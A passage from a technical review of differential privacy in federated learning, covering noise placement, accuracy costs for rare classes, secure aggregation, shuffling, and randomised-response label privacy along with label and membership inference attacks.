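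*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* tests a method that adapts the noise to each layer of a photograph classifier, with ε between 0.2 and 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the method improved accuracy by 33% over a baseline called Full DP. But δ is 0.02, which is one divided by the batch size of 50. A client that published one of its 50 examples in full, chosen at random, would satisfy this δ for any single example with ε = 0. Such a small ε therefore guarantees little privacy unless δ is much smaller.

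*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025) reports the most extreme contrary result. With 100 clients, its model recognised 96% of handwritten digits at ε = 1 and 75% at ε = 0.001, with δ at one in a billion. The guarantee at ε = 0.001 can't be a local one for whole datasets, because the Gaussian noise required would leave the 100 uploads carrying about a millionth of a bit of information in total, too little for a model to learn to recognise digits. The guarantee must cover something much smaller than a whole dataset, so the result doesn't conflict with the activity experiment.

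### Smaller models and more clients

Researchers who try to hide everything a client holds face the problem shown by the arithmetic at the start of this section. *Group privacy for personalized federated learning* (2022) tested Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, on a network with 1,206,590 parameters. It concluded that strong local privacy would destroy the network's accuracy, while useful accuracy required budgets so large that the guarantee was practically meaningless. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) compared three kinds of noise with 20 clients at ε between 100 and 200. Accuracy generally still rose as ε increased, so noise was reducing accuracy even at budgets that offer hardly any formal protection.

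One way to reduce the noise is to train fewer parameters. A company can take a network already trained on public photographs, freeze it, and have clients train only a new last layer. With 512 features and ten classes, clients train 5,130 parameters instead of 20 million. At σ = 7.5C and 10,000 clients, the noise is then about five times as long as the longest possible update, instead of 335 times.

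*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) tested how the size of such a layer affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.9% when the layer grew from 66 to 258 parameters at the same privacy guarantee. In a second setting it fell from 69.5% to 66.3%. Having four times as many parameters doubles the length of the noise vector, so the formula suggests a modest loss. Both layers are too small to be a typical ten-class classifier, and their sizes fit a two-class task, where guessing scores 50%. The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how well a small layer would do on a hard problem.

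A frozen network also lets a client add noise to features instead of gradients. In *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained network to turn each image into 512 features, then randomised those features before training. Accuracy remained acceptable at ε of 5 or more on three image datasets but fell sharply at ε of 1 to 2. This privacy budget covers one example's features, and the method as described leaves the label unchanged, so it wouldn't prevent label inference.

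They also designed an attack in which a malicious server tries to tell whether a particular image was in the batch. The attack was right at least 77% of the time at ε = 5 and about 99% at ε = 9, compared with 50% for guessing. This is consistent with the guarantee, which at ε = 5 with δ = 0 allows up to 99.3% accuracy in telling two equally likely inputs apart. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, but the models were hardly usable at that level.

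Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, note that gradients reveal more about images early in training if the model starts from pretrained weights. If clients train only the last layer of such a model, they upload only the entries that label attacks read. Clipping then shrinks those entries less, because other layers no longer take up part of the allowed length. A strict local guarantee covers both risks, but the same weak noise may protect labels less well when clients train a small layer than when they train the whole network.

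The other remedy is more data per client. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that final accuracy generally improved as each client's dataset grew, partly because the noise that protects whole clients then did less harm. This is probably because clients with more examples produce more similar gradients, which reinforce each other when averaged. The paper also proposes a training method that matches FedSGD's accuracy in fewer rounds, which would leave more of the privacy budget for each round.

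Recent experiments offer little direct evidence about very large federations. The activity study used 10 clients, the noise comparison used 20, and the digit study used 100. Estimates for thousands of clients therefore depend on the assumption that data from added clients is as useful as data from the existing ones.

### Who loses accuracy

Overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In the activity experiment, the six activities were roughly equally common, and overall accuracy fell by 4.8 points at σ = 0.2. That drop could come from a loss of about 5 points on every activity or a loss of about 29 points on just one.

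Rare classes are likely to lose the most accuracy. If only 1% of clients have examples of a class, those clients contribute at most 0.01C to the average gradient, even if their gradients all point the same way, while the noise in the average is the same as for any other class. Because the noise shrinks only as 1/√n, the federation needs 10,000 times as many clients for this class to stand out from the noise as clearly as one that every client holds. In general, a class held by a fraction f of clients needs 1/f² times as many.

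Clipping adds to the problem because it shortens only the largest gradients, and *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* found that under-represented groups tend to have larger gradients in central training. If a client with unusual data has a gradient of length 5 and every other client's gradient has length 1, clipping to length 1 cuts that client's influence by four fifths and leaves the other gradients unchanged.

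Stronger privacy sometimes reduces performance more for healthy people than for ill people. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts high blood pressure from data protected by randomised response, which replaces some true values with random ones. As ε decreased, the F1 score fell for both classes, but more for people without high blood pressure. The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A noisy model that labels too many people as ill would produce this pattern. Developers should therefore check every class for both missed cases and false alarms.

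Patients with a rare illness may need strict privacy most, but the noise that provides it makes the model least useful to them. Giving their examples more weight could help the model only up to the clipping threshold C, and raising C requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

### Sharing the noise between clients

A local privacy guarantee lowers accuracy considerably because every client must add enough noise to hide its data from a server that sees its individual upload. If the server sees only the sum of the uploads, each client can add less noise, because the combined noise protects them all.

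*AnoFel* (2023), a proposal for anonymous federated learning, notes that each client can add less noise when the server learns only the aggregate. Suppose n clients use secure aggregation and their sum needs noise with standard deviation σ. Each client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ/√n, and the variances add up to σ². When the server divides the sum by n, the noise on each entry of the average has standard deviation σ/n. If each client added the full σ locally, it would be σ/√n.

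The result is as accurate as central differential privacy with the same budget. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) uses a similar measure of the noise's effect, proportional to √(d · ln(1/δ))/(n · ε). This measure still grows with the size of the model, but it falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n. This is why the central scheme of Geyer and colleagues lost so little accuracy with 10,000 clients.

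The table applies this to the activity model, showing roughly how many clients would be needed to keep accuracy near 90% with an ε of about 1 over all 20 rounds. The last column shows what protection against the server would remain if the trust were misplaced.

| Method | Clients needed | What each client must trust | ε if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full local noise | about 280,000 | Only its own device and software | about 1 |
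| Shared noise with secure aggregation | about 530 | The aggregation protocol, and other clients to add their share | about 44 |
| Central noise | about 530 | The server | none |

With secure aggregation, a federation of a few hundred clients can thus achieve a strong privacy guarantee. The guarantee depends on enough of the other clients being honest, though not all of them need to be. If half the clients secretly reveal their noise to the server, the noise protecting the rest falls to about 71% of its original level, and an ε of 1 rises to about 1.5. Clients can compensate in advance by each adding 1.4 times as much noise. A server that can create fake clients is more dangerous, because it could group one real client with fakes that add no noise.

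*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) found consistently lower loss with shared noise than with full local noise. But both losses were close to 0.0001 at ε = 0.6, and without noise the loss was about a trillionth. The task was unusually easy, since the model fit its test data almost perfectly, so the comparison confirms that shared noise lowers loss but doesn't show by how much it would do so for images or sensor data.

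Hiding the uploads has practical drawbacks. You et al. consider combining secure aggregation with local noise an effective defence against their reconstruction attack, but warn that it requires a lot of communication and computing. Wainakh et al. note that the server can no longer check whether an update is useful or malicious. Gat and Sharif say this may make it harder to stop clients from planting hidden behaviour in the model.

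The sum also needs enough noise. Wang and colleagues showed that without it, a malicious server can recover each client's label counts. With the noise, the server can still estimate how common each label is across the federation, which is usually what training requires.

### Shuffling the uploads

Shuffling requires less cryptography. An intermediary removes names and addresses from the noisy uploads and mixes them, so the server sees every upload but doesn't know who sent which. Because each client's upload can be mixed with others that might equally well have come from that client, the combined privacy guarantee can be stronger than the one each client provides alone.

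Clients can therefore reach the same ε with less noise. If the intermediary reveals the senders to the server, each client still has the local guarantee from its own noise. With shared noise, a client that loses the protection of the sum has weaker remaining protection.

Mixing clients' uploads helps most when each client has a fairly small local ε. At ε = 284, an upload may fit one client's data so much better than anyone else's that mixing hardly hides it. As a rough worst-case guide, the number of clients has to be larger than e^ε, which is about 22,000 at ε = 10 and 26 billion at ε = 24.

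In the identity attack in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, the server recognised the senders of unprotected uploads almost every time from the contents alone, so removing the names would not have stopped it. Clipping and noise reduced the attack's accuracy to near chance, but a client that relies on shuffling needs a bound that also holds for better attacks. Secure aggregation is therefore more promising for large models with weak local noise, because the server never receives an individual upload.

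## Randomising the labels instead of the gradients

Gradient noise has to hide everything an upload depends on, so a large model loses most of its accuracy. A client that mainly wants to protect its labels can randomise them before training, then compute and send ordinary gradients. The model loses much less accuracy this way, but the method protects only the labels, and only one example at a time.

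### Randomised response

The method comes from survey research, where Warner proposed it in 1965 so that people could answer sensitive questions without revealing the truth for certain. With K classes, the client keeps an example's true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other labels at random. Each wrong label then has probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1), so no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another. This is local differential privacy for that one label, with δ = 0.

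In *Privacy-preserving Distributed Machine Learning via Local Randomization and ADMM Perturbation* (2019), users randomise their labels this way before sending them to a server. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) applies the same formula to six categories of self-reported race and ethnicity.

With nine classes, as in the Wetlab recordings, and ε = 2, the client keeps the true label 48% of the time and picks each wrong label 6.5% of the time. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples belong to a rare class. About 96 of them keep their label, while about 637 of the other 9,800 examples receive it at random, so only 13% of the examples that carry the rare label belong to that class.

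| ε | True label kept | Genuine labels, class with 2% of the data | Genuine labels, class with 60% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 48% | 13% | 92% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 99% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Small privacy budgets hide rare classes well, but the model then has to learn them from examples that are mostly mislabelled. More classes also make the labels noisier. At ε = 2, the client keeps 88% of labels unchanged with two classes and only 7% with 100. *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces each label with a random vector of K numbers, where K is the number of classes, instead of a single class. Its analysis suggests that performance then falls only slightly as K grows.

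### One draw for each label

Once the client has drawn a random label ỹ for an example with input x and true label y, it uses only x and ỹ. For any set S of possible uploads,

P[upload in S | x, y] = sum over k of P[ỹ = k | y] · P[upload in S | x, ỹ = k].

Only the first factor depends on the true label. Changing y multiplies that factor by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the whole sum by at most e^ε. This bound holds for a single gradient, a thousand gradients or the finished model, as long as the client keeps using the same ỹ. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) draw each randomised label once and reuse it in every pass through the data.

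A client that drew a new random label in each of ten passes would raise ε from 2 to 20. On average, the server would see the true label about five times and each wrong label less than once.

This guarantee doesn't require clipping the gradients or adding noise to them, so attacks such as LLBG still work, but they recover the randomised labels. Two examples of a rare class in a batch of 100 raise the expected count for that class from 6.5 to 7.3, while chance typically moves the count by about 2.5. A server that used the counts to judge whether the two examples were present could be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

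### Accuracy at stated budgets

Ghazi and colleagues tested randomised response on photographs, training one model on pooled data. The column of labels kept follows from the formula.

| Data | ε | True labels kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 23% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 45% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 86% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | No privacy | 100% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 17% | 21.0% |
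| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 60% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 97% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | No privacy | 100% | 76.4% |

A model can be far more accurate than its training labels. At ε = 1, 23% of CIFAR-10 photographs of cats carry the label "cat", and each wrong label appears on 8.5% of them. "Cat" is therefore still the most common label for pictures that look like cats.

With gradient noise, Gat and Sharif's CIFAR-100 model reached at most 33% accuracy, even at a local ε of about 20,900 per upload. However, that ε covers the whole batch, including the inputs, while the ε of 8 in the table covers a single label.

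Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the figures for plain randomised response in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*. They report accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 60.4% at ε = 1, 91.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% without privacy. Another method, PATE-FM, reached 91.3% at ε = 1. It trains several models on separate shares of the true labels, adds noise to their combined predictions and trains a final model on the result. It therefore needs a trusted party with access to the images and the true labels, and a client in federated learning may not have one.

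In *BlockRR*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested rare classes by cutting four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to between 1.3% and 2.3% of the training data each. They compared plain randomised response with two methods that use the class frequencies. These are the results at ε = 2.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the four rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 92.3% | 82–86% |
| Randomised response | 79.1% | 36–60% |
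| RRWithPrior | 78.9% | 0% |
| BlockRR | 79.1% | 16–37% |

The three private methods look equally good overall, but one of them never recognises any of the rare classes. Plain randomised response does better on these classes than expected, given that only 9% to 15% of its labels for them are genuine, but at ε = 0.6 it recognises only about 1% of their pictures.

RRWithPrior, which Ghazi and colleagues introduced, fails on rare classes because it maximises the chance that the randomised label is correct. Suppose 60% of a wearer's windows are null, eight activities have 5% each, and ε is 2. Randomising over all nine classes gives the right label 48% of the time, but always answering "null" gives it 60%. The method therefore labels every window null, so the labels reveal nothing and a model trained on them can't learn to recognise the activities. BlockRR applies different rules to common and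 rare labels to reduce this effect.

### When the model can predict the label anyway

An accurate model can expose its training labels even if the training protected them. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has the training inputs and runs the finished model on them. One CIFAR-10 model trained at ε = 0.1 predicted 86.9% of its training labels correctly.

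They prove that no ε above zero, however small, can guarantee an attack accuracy below 100%. Suppose 10,000 people have identical features and the same yes-or-no label. At ε = 0.1, each person's label stays the same with probability 52.5%, so about 5,250 of the randomised labels are correct. A model trained on these labels will almost certainly learn the correct majority label and predict it for all 10,000 people.

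Wu and colleagues reply that this shouldn't count as leakage. An attacker who already knew how features relate to labels could have made the same predictions without the training labels. What matters is how much the attacker gains over the best such prediction. If each label is independent of the other examples, they prove that the gain in accuracy is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

This upper bound is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 76 at ε = 2. The actual gain can be much smaller. With nine equally common classes, ε = 2 and inputs unrelated to the label, seeing the randomised label raises accuracy from 11% to 48%, a gain of 37 points.

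In Wu and colleagues' test on advertising data, the attack inferred about 97% of the labels correctly, roughly what it would have scored by guessing that nobody clicked on the advertisement, since 97% of users hadn't. When they gave clicks and non-clicks equal weight, the attack did no better at ε = 2 or below than they estimated it could do from the features alone. At those values of ε, though, none of the private models beat a constant prediction of the average click rate.

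*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison and also measures the gain as a ratio, because a small average gain can hide a few people whose labels become nearly certain. On both measures, randomised response offered a trade-off between privacy and accuracy about as good as, or better than, publishing only the share of positive labels in random groups.

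Kalemaj and colleagues turned the idea into a test for finished models. For each training example, the attacker receives either the true label or one that a separate reference model generated from the input, and must guess which it received. Success above 50% gives an estimated lower bound on ε, if the reference model's labels are realistic. For plain randomised response on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.43 at a stated ε of 1 and 2.0 at a stated ε of 10, compared with 2.1 without privacy protection. The attacker saw only the finished model, so a server that also receives gradients might learn more.

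The reply is convincing for advertising, where the platform already knows the inputs. In federated learning the server is not supposed to have them, and Wu and colleagues accept that this changes the result. An attacker can guess CIFAR-10 labels correctly 10% of the time without the photographs, but more than 80% of the time with them. Label privacy doesn't prevent an attacker from reconstructing the photographs to improve its guesses, whereas differential privacy for both inputs and labels limits the improvement.

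A client that randomises only its labels still sends exact gradients, so input reconstruction works as well as before. The server may infer that a photograph was labelled "truck", use that label to reconstruct the photograph, and see that it shows a cat. A diagnosis that is visible on a scan is exposed in the same way. To prevent this, the client also has to protect the gradients, for example by adding noise or by hiding its upload in a sum with other clients' uploads.

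### One activity, many labels

Label differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one label. But a single-class batch from a fitness tracker may contain 100 windows of the same activity, and the wearer wants to hide the activity rather than the label of one half-second step.

If the device randomises each of 100 windows separately at ε = 2, the factors of e^2 multiply. A given set of labels can then be up to e^200 times as likely under one activity as under another, so ε for the activity is 200. The server could identify the activity by counting the labels, since about 48 would be correct and six or seven would match each of the other activities. The limit that Wu and colleagues proved doesn't help, because consecutive windows are not independent.

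To keep ε at 2 for the whole batch, the device would have to use ε = 0.02 for each window. It would then keep the true label 11.3% of the time, barely more than the 11.1% it would get by picking one of the nine labels at random.

The device could instead draw one random label for the whole batch and give it to every window. The privacy budget ε for the batch is then 2, but the model gets only one independent label instead of 100. An activity that lasts half an hour also fills about 36 batches, so its total ε is about 72.

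Randomised labels also reveal how a client's data divide among the classes. In the case with 10,000 examples, a server that knows the randomisation rule can subtract the expected number of false labels and estimate that the rare class has 200 examples, give or take about 60.

### Which classes a client holds

A client may also want to hide which classes its data include. In *CMI*, Zheng and Li designed RR-Label for clients whose data cover only some of the classes. They tested it in 2023 against membership inference, not label inference.

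Each of 100 clients held 500 examples from half the classes. A malicious server altered the model it sent to its target client, then judged whether that client had trained on each of 200 examples. The client had trained on 100 of them, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, then the attack's, averaged over three runs.

| Defence | Shopping records | Hospital records | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
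|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2%, 99.3% | 52.9%, 91.5% | 81.0%, 88.3% | 56.7%, 98.0% |
| Clipping and noise (DP-SGD) | 45.4%, 80.2% | 39.7%, 71.3% | 31.4%, 75.0% | 3.0%, 72.7% |
| Randomised response within the client's classes | 49.8%, 77.3% | 19.4%, 72.3% | 24.9%, 75.0% | 15.6%, 73.7% |
| RR-Label | 55.1%, 56.2% | 39.5%, 55.3% | 63.9%, 51.8% | 28.2%, 54.8% |

The 75% scores on CIFAR-10 probably reflect leaked label information. A server that learned only which five classes the client holds could answer "member" for every example from those classes. It would be right for all 100 members and for the half of the non-members that come from the other five classes, which gives a score of 75%. Zheng and Li likewise attribute the attack's success against these two defences to the client's uneven mix of classes.

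RR-Label replaces some of the client's labels with random labels from the classes the client lacks. In these tests, it reduced the attack's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing, and the model was more accurate than under clipping and noise on three of the four datasets. The published description is unclear about how many labels are randomised. As printed, the procedure changes 70% to 85% of them, but the intended rate may have been 15% to 30%.

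RR-Label has no finite ε at either rate because it never changes a label to one of the client's own classes, so any such label that appears is genuine. A server that can count the randomised labels from the gradients could also work out which classes the client holds. If a client with five equally common classes out of ten changes 30% of its labels, each class it holds makes up about 14% of the labels and each class it lacks about 6%.
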